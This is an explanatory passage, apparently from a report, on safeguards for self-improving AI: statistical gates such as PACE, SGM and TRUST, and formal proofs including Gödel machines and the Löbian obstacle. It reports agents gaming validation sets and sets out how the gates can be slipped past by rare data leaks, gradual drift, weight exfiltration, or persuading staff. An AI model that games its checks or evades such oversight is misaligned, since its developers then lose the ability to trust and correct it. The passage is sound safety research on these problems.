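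Time pressure weakens a classifier's evidence. If a candidate's score is the average of independent noisy tests, and test noise is the main source of variation, the separation is proportional to the square root of the number of tests per candidate. Suppose a laboratory has 100 safe candidates, a separation of 2 and a risk budget of 1. It can expect to accept 37 of them. If ten times as many safe candidates arrive and the total number of tests stays the same, the separation falls to 0.63, each candidate's share of the risk budget falls to 0.001, and the laboratory can expect to accept only about 7 of the 1,000. It would accept more if it tested only 100 candidates, chosen at random.

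A ball verifier takes almost no time to run between full checks, but if a full check is rushed, every acceptance that depends on it becomes less reliable. The 50-prompt experiment with Qwen shows how much the thoroughness of a full check can matter, since the ten-prompt check had found nothing wrong in a very similar run.

None of this depends directly on R. Burtsev's formula for R does not include how sharply a model's behaviour responds to its weights, and Scrivens's formula for r does not include feedback between AI and research. The idea that L rises as R approaches 1 is conjecture. Testing it would require measuring L in comparable ways, including in harmful directions, across several generations of models with known R.

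## Statistical tests for a sequence of updates

A ball verifier can't certify changes to prompts, tools or architecture. Systems that make such changes usually rely on a much simpler check, which runs the current version and the candidate on a set of validation tasks and keeps the candidate if it scores higher. Over a long run, this rule, called greedy acceptance, accepts many useless changes and some harmful ones. Statistical tests can reject most of these, but they also reject more good candidates than greedy acceptance does.

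### How greedy acceptance goes wrong

Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, and the two get different results on 10 of 40 validation tasks. The candidate is equally likely to win or lose each of those ten, so it has a 38% chance of winning more than half of them. A greedy gate, which accepts any candidate with more wins than losses, would accept about 11 out of 30 such candidates. Even a slightly worse candidate, with a 40% chance of winning each of the ten, would be accepted 17% of the time.

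*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this effect in small language models that revised their own prompts for school mathematics problems. The gate reused 40 validation problems, and a separate set of 120 showed whether each accepted change had helped. When no real improvement was available, greedy acceptance still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them failed to help. The weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

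*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes one such mistake. A program-writing agent changed its stopping rule to finish once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem. Of 40 validation problems, the new version did better on four, worse on two and the same on 34. The average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate accepted the change. But on 300 test problems, the score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of these problems asked how many days off a Martian year could contain. The year in its first example was a whole number of weeks, and the new version's program ignored leftover days when it calculated the maximum.

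A larger validation set reduces the noise, but reusing the set causes a separate error. The proposer learns which validation tasks failed and can write changes that fix only those tasks. In an experiment designed to provoke this, Gao and colleagues used the same 20 questions to generate changes and to judge them. The validation score rose by 24.4 points. The test score was up 5.1 points after the first round, but by the tenth it was 2.2 points below where it started. One accepted change stored the correct answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album. A test question about a different album triggered the same memory, which altered how the agent chose its sources and made it drop one it needed. The change improved no test answers and made 13 worse.

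### Testing by betting

An e-value measures evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of wealth and, on every task where the two versions differ, bets a fraction λ of it on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ, a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ, and a tie leaves it alone. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then gives

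P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Because of the word "ever", the tester can check the wealth after every task and stop as soon as it is high enough. Doing this with an ordinary significance test would inflate its error rate.

PACE applies this test to each candidate with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so a candidate needs an e-value of at least 20 to be accepted. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. If each changed score counts as a full win or loss, the stopping-rule update above would have had an e-value of only 1.5⁴ × 0.5², or about 1.3. ZayxShawn also planted one harmful instruction in the prompt, so removing it was a large, known improvement. PACE accepted the removal and nothing else, while 30% to 42% of the greedy gate's acceptances were false. PACE needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early on clear cases.

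The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so PACE could accept an average of five out of 100 useless candidates. The fixed bet also makes PACE miss small improvements. At λ = 0.5, the e-value grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the versions differ, so the test will usually reject a candidate that wins 60%, even though it is a real improvement. Averaging several betting fractions reduces this problem.

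### Limiting the chance of any false acceptance

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, control the error over the whole run. Their method, SGM, replaces the proof that a Gödel machine requires with a statistical test, and gives the k-th test a false acceptance rate αₖ out of a total risk budget δ. The chance of any false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances:

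P(any false acceptance) ≤ Σ αₖ ≤ δ

The tests don't have to be independent. For a run with no fixed end, one choice is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. With a budget of δ = 5%, the required e-value is 40 for the first candidate, 2,200 for the tenth and 202,000 for the hundredth. At a betting fraction of 0.5, reaching those thresholds takes 10, 19 and 31 straight wins, respectively. SGM also assumes that candidates can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

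Wu and colleagues compared SGM with separate 5% tests in simulations where they knew the true effect of every change. SGM falsely accepted a change in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% for the separate tests. Nearly all of the difference came from changes with no effect, because harmful changes rarely passed either gate. When the largest available gains were small, SGM accepted 0.32 improvements per run and the separate tests accepted 1.30. In a second experiment, on settings for numerical integration, a gate with only a brief screening test accepted a harmful change in 76.5% of runs. SGM and the separate tests accepted no harmful changes, but SGM used more evaluations and ended with a slightly lower score. In these experiments, controlling the error rate for the whole run rather than for each candidate prevented very little harm.

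The evidence from real training is a single run in which SGM decided whether to accept two candidate updates to an image classifier. The first candidate won 3,941 of 25,000 comparisons and lost 954, and SGM accepted it. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate won 401 and lost 405, and SGM rejected it. Wu and colleagues first posted the method in October 2025, and in a revised version of the paper they treat an earlier 40-round run as exploratory. Nobody has yet shown how SGM performs over a long run of real training.

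### Limiting the share of harmful updates

TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, allows some harmful updates as long as they are a small share of the accepted ones. It limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected value of

(accepted updates that lose at least ε) / (all accepted updates)

where ε is the loss the developer is willing to tolerate. In round t, the gate tests the candidate at the level

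αₜ = ρₜBₜ(R + 1)

up to a fixed maximum. Here Bₜ is the remaining budget, ρₜ is the fraction of it to spend in this round and R is the number of updates accepted so far. The gate accepts if the e-value reaches 1/αₜ. A language model can raise or lower ρₜ after reading the proposed change, but it has to do so before validation. The guarantee holds even if the model's judgment is poor.

Suppose the budget is 10%, the run lasts 100 rounds and the gate divides the budget equally among them. Each round then gets 0.1/100 = 0.001. Before the first acceptance R is 0, so α is 0.001 and the candidate needs an e-value of at least 1,000. With no loss tolerance and no correction for reused tasks, the bets work as in PACE. At a betting fraction of 0.5, a candidate with no losses needs 18 wins, because 17 give an e-value of 1.5¹⁷ ≈ 985 and 18 give about 1,478. With one loss it needs 19 wins, and with five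 it needs 26.

After five acceptances, α is 0.006 and the threshold falls to about 167. The next candidate needs 13 straight wins to reach it, since 12 give 130 and 13 give 195.

| Updates accepted so far | α for the next candidate | Required e-value | Straight wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 167 | 13 |
| 49 | 0.05 | 20 | 8 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 10 | 6 |

The threshold can fall because each new mistake adds less to the share of accepted updates that are harmful. If the gate has already accepted R updates, the next one will make up at most 1/(R + 1) of the final total. A harmful candidate gets through with probability at most α, so it adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected share. The gate deducts this amount from its budget each round, and the deductions never total more than the budget. With the same budget split equally across rounds, SGM would require a threshold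 of 1,000 in every round.

### How the gates compare

Gao and colleagues tested five gates on HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles), DROP (reading questions that involve reasoning with numbers) and APPS (programming problems). The agents ran on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They edited their own reasoning rules, source selection, memory and workflow, but the models' weights stayed fixed. Each of the six combinations of benchmark and model had five runs of 30 rounds. A gate could use up to 40 tasks per round from a pool of 200, and the researchers measured the real effect on 300 other tasks. TRUST had a budget of 30% and a tolerance of 10 points. The table averages the reported results over the six combinations.

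| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that didn't improve the test score | Improving candidates accepted | Largest fall in test score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.64 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.40 | 1.11% | 8% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.77 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

The 45.59% and 2.78% rates count accepted updates that had no effect as well as harmful ones. The standard errors show that the whole 2.78% comes from two of TRUST's thirty runs, one in which half of the accepted updates failed to help and another in which a third did. TRUST's lead over greedy acceptance is small, at 1.2 points, and greedy acceptance gained more in two of the six combinations. TRUST's scores were also steadier, which is a clearer advantage. It rejected about 86% of the improving candidates and still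 finished slightly ahead because it kept almost everything it gained.

The starting agents had deliberate faults, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title on the page. Much of the 24.84-point gain therefore came from repairing these faults, and such repairs are easier to detect than small improvements to a good system.

The comparison also puts SGM at a disadvantage. With 40 tasks, the standard Hoeffding formula requires an average gain of about 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last, while the betting test that Wu and colleagues now recommend can require less evidence.

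TRUST's results depend heavily on its tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, as in the worked example, it accepted no updates on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, even with the 30% budget. With a tolerance of 10 points, a tie counts as evidence for the candidate. At a betting fraction of 0.5, each tie multiplies the e-value by about 1.056, so 40 ties and no wins bring it to 8.7. With a tolerance of 15 points, 58% of the accepted updates failed to improve the test score.

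### Reused validation tasks

The gate draws 40 random tasks per round from a pool of 200, so after ten rounds it has used about 89% of the pool, and the proposer has received feedback from those tasks. TRUST allows for this by making the bets less favourable when the next task may be a repeat. The size of the correction, β, was 0.01 in the main experiments, which assumes that reuse makes an unacceptable candidate look at most 2 points better than it is. The guarantee fails if this assumption is wrong.

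Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right β from data. In the overfitting experiment, the validation and test scores moved about 27 points apart in ten rounds, or 2.7 points per round. This was an extreme case, but it shows that 2 points isn't a safe allowance for every proposer. A larger β makes the gate stricter. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, raising β from 0.01 to 0.03 cut the share of accepted updates that didn't help from 10% to zero, but also cut the final gain from 11.6 to 7.1 points.

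In the image experiment, Wu and colleagues avoided such an assumption by making a narrower claim. They froze each candidate and then drew images at random from a fixed pool. The test remains valid however often images repeat, but the certificate covers only accuracy on that pool. A candidate that had memorised the pool would pass but might be no better on other images.

REUSE, the method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), restricts what the proposer can learn. The proposer may use separate development data freely, but from the validation set it receives only the gate's decisions. If the gate has accepted p updates before round t and each round has K candidates, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories of decisions, where C counts the ways of choosing the p rounds. REUSE divides its total budget α among all of them, so each comparison gets

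δ = α · wₜ · vₚ / [C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹]

with wₜ = 1/[t(t + 1)] and vₚ = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)]. With a 5% budget and eight candidates per round, the level in round 100 after five acceptances is about 6 × 10⁻²¹. A candidate would need 68 straight wins, which is feasible only with a large validation set.

Sun and colleagues ran 200 rounds of self-improvement on a forest classification task, with 2,000 validation examples and 30 repetitions. Greedy acceptance accepted 75 false improvements, a PACE-style gate accepted four, and REUSE accepted none. But greedy acceptance gained 7.04 points and REUSE gained 7.02, so the false improvements did almost no damage on this task. An SGM-style gate that split the budget evenly also accepted no false improvements, but it gained only 2.35 points. The error levels alone probably don't explain REUSE's advantage over that gate, because by the formula REUSE is stricter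 after its first acceptance.

### What the tests certify

SGM, PACE and TRUST all test average performance on a chosen evaluation. Suppose an agent gets better at programming but also starts sending private data to a stranger in one task in 10,000. Forty programming tasks would almost certainly not reveal the leak, and the higher score would help the new version pass.

An average can also rise while the system gets worse at tasks it used to handle. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets separate conditions for tasks the incumbent failed and tasks it completed. If the incumbent fails 20% of tasks and the rule allows an average change of 5 points on the other 80%, that change could lower the overall score by 4 points, so the gains on failed tasks must add more than 4.

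A developer could use TRUST's formula with a safety score instead, giving each version 1 on a task if it takes no forbidden action and 0 if it does. But if the incumbent never takes a forbidden action in testing, no candidate can score higher on any task, so a gate with no tolerance would never accept one. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and a betting fraction of 0.5, each task on which neither version takes a forbidden action multiplies the e-value by about 1.0005. Reaching an e-value of 1,000 takes about 13,800 such tasks.

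The tolerance also applies separately to each update, so after 100 accepted updates the rate of forbidden actions could have risen by almost 10 percentage points without any single update counting as harmful. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of medical software by Feng and colleagues, which examined this kind of gradual decline under the name "bio-creep". Comparing each candidate with the original system as well as the incumbent would reveal the decline.

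### Any error or a share of errors

Limiting the share of bad updates makes sense when staff can undo them. A bad prompt, for example, lowers performance only until somebody restores the old one, and good updates can make up for the loss. Such a limit is the wrong criterion if one update could do irreversible harm, for example by letting an agent copy its weights to an outside server. With a 10% limit and 50 accepted updates, about five could be harmful on average, and the other 45 wouldn't repair the damage.

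TRUST's threshold also falls with each accepted update, however trivial. In the worked example, 49 trivial improvements would lower the threshold for the fiftieth acceptance from 1,000 to 20, even if that candidate were far riskier than all the others. The guarantee is also an average over runs, so a gate would satisfy a 10% limit even if it accepted no harmful updates in nine runs out of ten and only harmful ones in the tenth.

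SGM's criterion suits irreversible changes better, but only with a much smaller budget than 5% or 10%. Cutting the budget to one in a million over 100 candidates raises the required e-value to 100 million. That takes 46 straight wins instead of 18, so a candidate that wins consistently can still meet a very strict limit. However, the one-in-a-million figure is only as reliable as the assumptions about the data, and Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee puts no limit on catastrophic losses. A developer could reasonably use TRUST for prompt edits and keep a stricter gate, with its own safety tests, for changes to an agent's permissions or weights.

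### The tests under the three pressures

Testing ten times as many candidates leaves each with a tenth of the risk budget. In the worked example, this raises the number of straight wins needed for the first acceptance from 18 to 23. That increase is much milder than the drop in acceptances that limits safe/unsafe classifiers, but small improvements become very hard to confirm. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a candidate with a true gain of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of passing a separate 5% test and a 4.6% chance of passing SGM's tenth test. No test limited to the same 512 observations could have raised the second figure above 14.6%.

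More candidates also take more work to evaluate. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, reduce this work by comparing all the candidates in a batch with the same set of results from the incumbent, and by using earlier scores to predict new ones. In six recorded runs in which a model rewrote its own instructions, their method reached a decision in every round using an average of 19.4% of the possible scores, and made no wrong decisions. Its certificate covers only the fixed table of tasks.

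When there is little time for testing, these gates mostly reject more updates. Suppose the two versions differ on a quarter of the tasks and the candidate wins 70% of those. Reaching an e-value of 1,000 would typically take about 360 tasks. With 40 tasks, the versions would differ on about ten, and even if the candidate won all ten, the e-value would be only 58. Progress slows, but the limit on false acceptances still holds unless the laboratory responds to the rejections by raising the budget or the tolerance.

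The gate compares only results, so it can test larger and stranger changes, such as a new architecture, as easily as a new prompt. But the tasks that matter may change along with the system, for example when an agent learns to use a web browser. Cai and colleagues account for this by subtracting the total drift in the task mix from the certified gains. If 3% of the mix changed in each of ten rounds, the deduction would be up to 30 points, more than TRUST's average gain.

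In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) identifies the deeper problem that a self-modifying agent produces the data, the evaluator and the components on which its own guarantee depends. Sengupta's design confines changes to a small adapter and the software around a frozen model, and tests each change against a fixed error budget. Wu and colleagues observe that this combination has not yet been proved safe when the agent's own changes shift the data, and that starting a new budget for each period doesn't solve the problem. Drawing fresh tasks from recent use before every test would help with both reuse and drift, but a developer can't sample in advance the tasks that people will send only once the new version is in use.

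## Proving that a successor is safe

Even a strict statistical gate adds a new risk of error with every candidate it is used to evaluate. With formal proofs, the risk doesn't build up this way, because a thousand correct proofs from the same axioms share a single risk, that the axioms are false.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described the strictest design of this kind. The machine starts with a program for dealing with the outside world, which may be quite a poor one, and a second program that searches for proofs. Once it has proved that a particular rewrite of its code would be useful, it carries out the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. "Useful" refers to the machine's utility, which is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

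u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(end of life)]

The proofs start from six kinds of axiom, all stored in the machine's own code:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each computation and action, and define which inputs count as reward.
- Environment axioms limit how the outside world can respond.
- Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.
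- Initial-state axioms describe the machine's starting code.
- Utility axioms define u.

A program can contain a full description of itself, even though this may seem circular. Programmers can write a one- or two-line Python program that prints its own source code, and the same technique works here.

Before it rewrites itself, the machine must prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In simplified form:

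u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the present program)

A machine that keeps running its present program also keeps searching for rewrites, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of any better one it might find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility, only prove which is higher.

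#### Why the optimality is relative

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still be false. For example, if the environment axioms state that a robot's battery never overheats, the machine could correctly prove from them that a faster motor program is better, switch to it and set the battery on fire. The guarantee holds in the real world only if the axioms are true of it, at least in what they imply about rewrites.

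The Gödel machine's guarantee is also relative to its utility function, u, so it ensures safety only if someone has already expressed safety in u. If u contains no penalty for harming bystanders, a provably optimal rewrite may harm them.

#### Why nobody has built a full version

Searching for a proof can take too long to be practical. Schmidhuber's proof searcher tries out programs that write proofs and gives shorter programs more time. A program of ℓ instructions, each from a set of K, has weight P = K^(−ℓ) and runs for 2ⁱP steps in phase i of the search. This method is as fast as the best proof-writing program up to a constant factor, but that factor is proportional to 1/P. For a program of 30 instructions from a set of ten, 1/P is 10³⁰. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps per second would take roughly 30,000 years to reach that program's first step. The machine could rewrite its searcher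 to be faster, but it would have to use the original searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

The axioms are another reason. Schmidhuber gives the easy example of a world in which the best possible life is pressing a lever repeatedly. A short proof can then show that the machine should stop its preparations and start pressing. Nobody has comparable axioms for an office or a research laboratory.

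Finally, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some real improvements. People can accept a change on evidence without a proof, although Schmidhuber argues that they too can't do much when no proof exists. For example, a new version that wins 300 of 400 fair comparisons with the old one is probably better. As a gate, a Gödel machine with true axioms would have a false acceptance rate of zero, but its true acceptance rate would probably also be close to zero for any realistic task.

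### Why an agent can't simply trust its successor's proofs

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to hand over control to a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed that the agent can't approve even this successor in the obvious way.

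Write □P for "T proves P". The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. If the successor takes an action, then □(the action is safe).
2. If □(the action is safe), then the action is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

Step 1 follows from the successor's code. Step 2 looks like common sense, but the agent can't generally prove it in T, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

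If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. To establish step 2 for every possible action, the agent would therefore have to prove each one safe separately, including actions that only the more intelligent successor would think of.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and we add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove P. But if T doesn't prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. "P is false" therefore contradicts T, so T proves P.

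If T could prove step 2 for every statement, it could prove step 2 for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. This doesn't mean that the successor is dangerous or that T's proofs are wrong. People can have good reasons to believe that everything T proves is true, even though T can't prove this.

The Gödel machine has the same difficulty, because it continues to act on proofs after a rewrite. Even switching to a faster proof searcher is hard for it to justify with its own proofs, because finding later rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, which depends on whether the conclusions of the later proofs are true.

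#### Trust down a chain of successors

A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and build each further system by adding axioms that state that the previous system's proofs are true:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + "whatever Tₙ proves is true"

An agent that uses T₁₀ can complete step 2 for a successor that uses T₉. That successor can approve one that uses T₈, and so on. After ten generations the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor by this route. Each generation may be more intelligent than the last, but it has to reason from weaker axioms. Starting with a higher-numbered system only delays reaching T₀. At 1,000 handovers a day, a line of agents that began with the millionth system would reach T₀ in less than three years.

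Unlimited trust would create a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button but has no deadline. At each step it may press the button, or leave it to its next version if it can prove that the button will be pressed. If every version fully trusted the one after it, each could leave the button to the next, and none would ever press it.

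### Ways around the obstacle

#### Abstract reasoning

An agent that could predict a more intelligent successor's actions in detail would already be as intelligent as the successor. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A paper by Fallenstein and Soares, introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), argues that agents must therefore reason about their successors abstractly. The online explainer *Vingean reflection* compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers couldn't predict its moves but knew from the way it searched that its moves were aimed at winning.

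In a formal proof, Vingean reflection means making statements about "every action the successor takes" without listing the actions. The three-step argument above already has that form, so Vingean reflection describes what a good proof would look like but doesn't remove Löb's obstacle. A developer would also learn only that the successor has a certain property, not what it will do. Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but they study proofs because they consider them the best available model of abstract reasoning.

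#### Trust for a limited time

An agent can also accept less than full trust in its successor. Zhang and colleagues have a program simulate its own code for a fixed number of steps and evaluate only what happens in those steps. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because running a program for 1,000 steps shows directly what it does in those steps. The check covers nothing later, so a version that behaved well for 1,000 steps and badly afterward would pass.

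#### Probabilities in place of proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation to find conditions under which an agent doesn't want to modify itself. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in.

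The rule removes one common motive for self-modification. Suppose a perfect predictor of the agent tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so agents that follow the two most common decision theories would refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent would pay without being rewritten, so it doesn't have this motive.

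However, an updateless agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, and can't remember its first choice when making the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent assigns probability q to its other choice being green, it expects 10q dollars from pressing green and 5(1 − q) from pressing red, so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3. This agent would gain from rewriting itself to press green both times.

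Demski and colleagues assume that such coordination problems don't arise, that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent doesn't underestimate how good its future choices will be. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they concede that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

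The theorem leaves out the main reason real systems modify themselves, which is to think faster or better. In the model, a self-modification can only fix some future action in advance, so such improvements would bring the agent no benefit. An agent with no strict preference may be indifferent, and could then still remove a safeguard. Demski and colleagues present their results as preliminary sketches and say that a realistic theorem would have to cover agents with limited computing power.

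#### A fixed checker outside the system

Another option is to require the successor to supply a proof about each change it proposes, which an external checker verifies, instead of giving general approval to its future proofs. The people who built the checker are the ones who believe that accepted proofs are true. Their reasoning isn't confined to T, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent them from believing this.

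*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small working system of this kind. Since the early 1980s, some programming languages have let a program alter the interpreter that runs it. Such programs are very hard to reason about. Mitchell Wand showed in 1998 that in one such setting, two programs are safely interchangeable only if they are identical except for their variable names. In Amin's system, a person or a language model may propose a change to the interpreter, but the proposal must include a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof must show that everything that worked before will still give the same result.

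One proposed change made expressions that begin with a number multiply, so that (2 3 4) means 2 × 3 × 4 and gives 24. Existing sums such as 1 + 2 kept their old results, and the checker accepted the change. Another proposal would have doubled every numerical result. The checker rejected it because no valid proof was possible. Since every accepted change preserves the old results, any sequence of accepted changes does too.

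The rule doesn't restrict new behaviour, so in a system with more powers a change could give a dangerous meaning to an expression that used to cause an error. The system can revise the acceptance rule, but only with approval from a gate one level up, and the program that checks the proofs stays fixed. A system under a fixed checker therefore can't adopt a stronger logic on its own authority, or make any improvement for which it can't find a proof. Losing the stronger logic matters little in practice, because today's proof checkers can already express almost all ordinary mathematics, but losing the unproved improvements is much more serious.

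### Whether an agent keeps its goal

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent will protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the present one. Everitt and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether this argument holds depends on how the agent values the future.

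An agent that values each delivered parcel at 1 and expects to deliver 100 could rewrite its utility function to score doing nothing at 1,000. If it judges the future by the utility function it will have then, it compares 1,000 with 100 and makes the change. If it uses its present utility function, it foresees that no parcels will arrive, scores the change at 0 and refuses. An agent may also change its goal by accident if it doesn't realise that it can modify itself. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its present utility function.

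"Harmless" here means harmless to the goal. An agent with a bad goal would protect it just as firmly, including from people who wanted to correct it.

The result also requires an agent that always makes the best choice. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek et al., 2020) examines four kinds of imperfect agent. It found that misalignment could grow exponentially over time if the agent sometimes made slightly suboptimal choices, but didn't grow if the flaw was a slightly wrong goal, an inaccurate model of the world or the wrong rate of discounting future rewards.

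An agent that discounts future rewards and makes only small errors of judgement could replace itself with one that makes large errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent values rewards 10% less for each step of delay, and each of its choices may fall short of the best one by up to 0.01 in present value. A loss at step 20 counts for only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its full size, so the agent may accept a rewrite that loses 0.08 at that step. At step 44 it may accept a loss of about 1, a hundred times the original error. A gate that gave later losses their full weight would be more likely to reject the rewrite.

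Both papers are about agents that choose whether to change their goals. A language model's values can also change without the model choosing it. When researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, for example, the models became malicious in unrelated conversations. A theorem about what an agent would choose doesn't rule out such changes.

### The introspection threshold

A system needs an accurate description of what it is changing to prove anything about a change to itself. Zhang and colleagues derive their introspection threshold from this need. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with a complete description of itself, which it can simulate, evaluate and revise. A 1938 theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs with such a description exist. These programs can match a Gödel machine, but only after Zhang and colleagues give them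 its axioms, proof searcher and acceptance rule.

Their argument that introspection is necessary applies only to systems that receive no copy of their own code from outside. They acknowledge that a system can modify itself without introspection if the environment supplies the code, but they count such a system as below the threshold because it depends on external support. In practice, every language model's weights are in files on a computer, and a model with the right permissions can edit them with ordinary tools, much as Fan and colleagues' household agent edited its own. A system in a laboratory with R well above 1 could therefore keep improving itself without ever crossing the introspection threshold, which makes the threshold a poor warning sign.

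Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no safety rule written into a program's own code is guaranteed to survive, because some sequence of self-modifications will rewrite it. Their proof does not establish this, because it replaces the program's own modification procedure with one that works through every possible text in turn. By the paper's own definition, a program modifies itself with the procedure it contains, so if that procedure never alters the safety rule or itself, both survive. The paper's practical advice to put safety rules where the system has no permission to write is still good, because withholding permission is far easier than proving that a learned procedure will never touch a rule.

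Zhang and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether language models have special access to their own workings. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained for the task. Another study, of 21 models, found no sign of special access. Zhang and colleagues describe current models as having only "quasi-introspection". They offer no scale for measuring how far a model is from the threshold, and they leave open whether the transition would be sudden or gradual. They also claim that self-modification becomes "inherently unpredictable" as systems approach the threshold, but neither their theorems nor the studies they review support this.

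### What AI-written proofs change

For decades the main practical objection to formal proof was the amount of work it took. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One proof, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

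A small program checks each proof, so developers don't have to trust the AI that wrote it, or even understand the proof. A model with bad intentions could not get a false claim past a correct checker. This is especially useful during rapid self-improvement, because AI that produces more candidate successors should also be able to write more proofs.

#### The specification

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but people still have to decide whether that theorem is the one they need. Suppose a language model proves that single-threaded programs built from a certain software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover multithreaded programs or larger inputs, and a program without memory errors can still leak a user's passwords.

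Those gaps are easy to see because "memory error" has a precise definition, unlike "helping people commit fraud." A specification that rules out such help would have to define which requests are attempts at fraud and which replies would help, even though the same invoice template can be useful to both an honest shopkeeper and a criminal. A developer could let a trained classifier decide, but the theorem would then guarantee only that the model's replies pass the classifier, which can make mistakes.

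An AI could also draft the specification, but a dishonest or careless one could make it so weak that almost any program would satisfy it. A person who understands both the formal language and the danger therefore has to read the specification carefully, though this is far less work than reading the proof.

#### Code and learned weights

Programmers write code in parts with intended purposes, so it is possible to prove what each part does and combine the results. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training, and no one assigned a purpose to any of them. Proving that the surrounding program multiplies the weights correctly doesn't show whether the model is helpful or was trained to sabotage its users. Mathematical limits on what the weights can do, like those behind certified regions, are still far too loose to be useful for a whole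 modern language model.

The most useful theorems now available are therefore about the software around the model. A developer might prove that no new version can go into use without passing the gate. This guarantee holds for any weights, even those of a successor much more capable than its developers expected, just as an operating system can block any program from deleting files outside a folder. But it covers only actions that go through the verified software, so an agent that can't copy a file might still persuade an employee to copy it.

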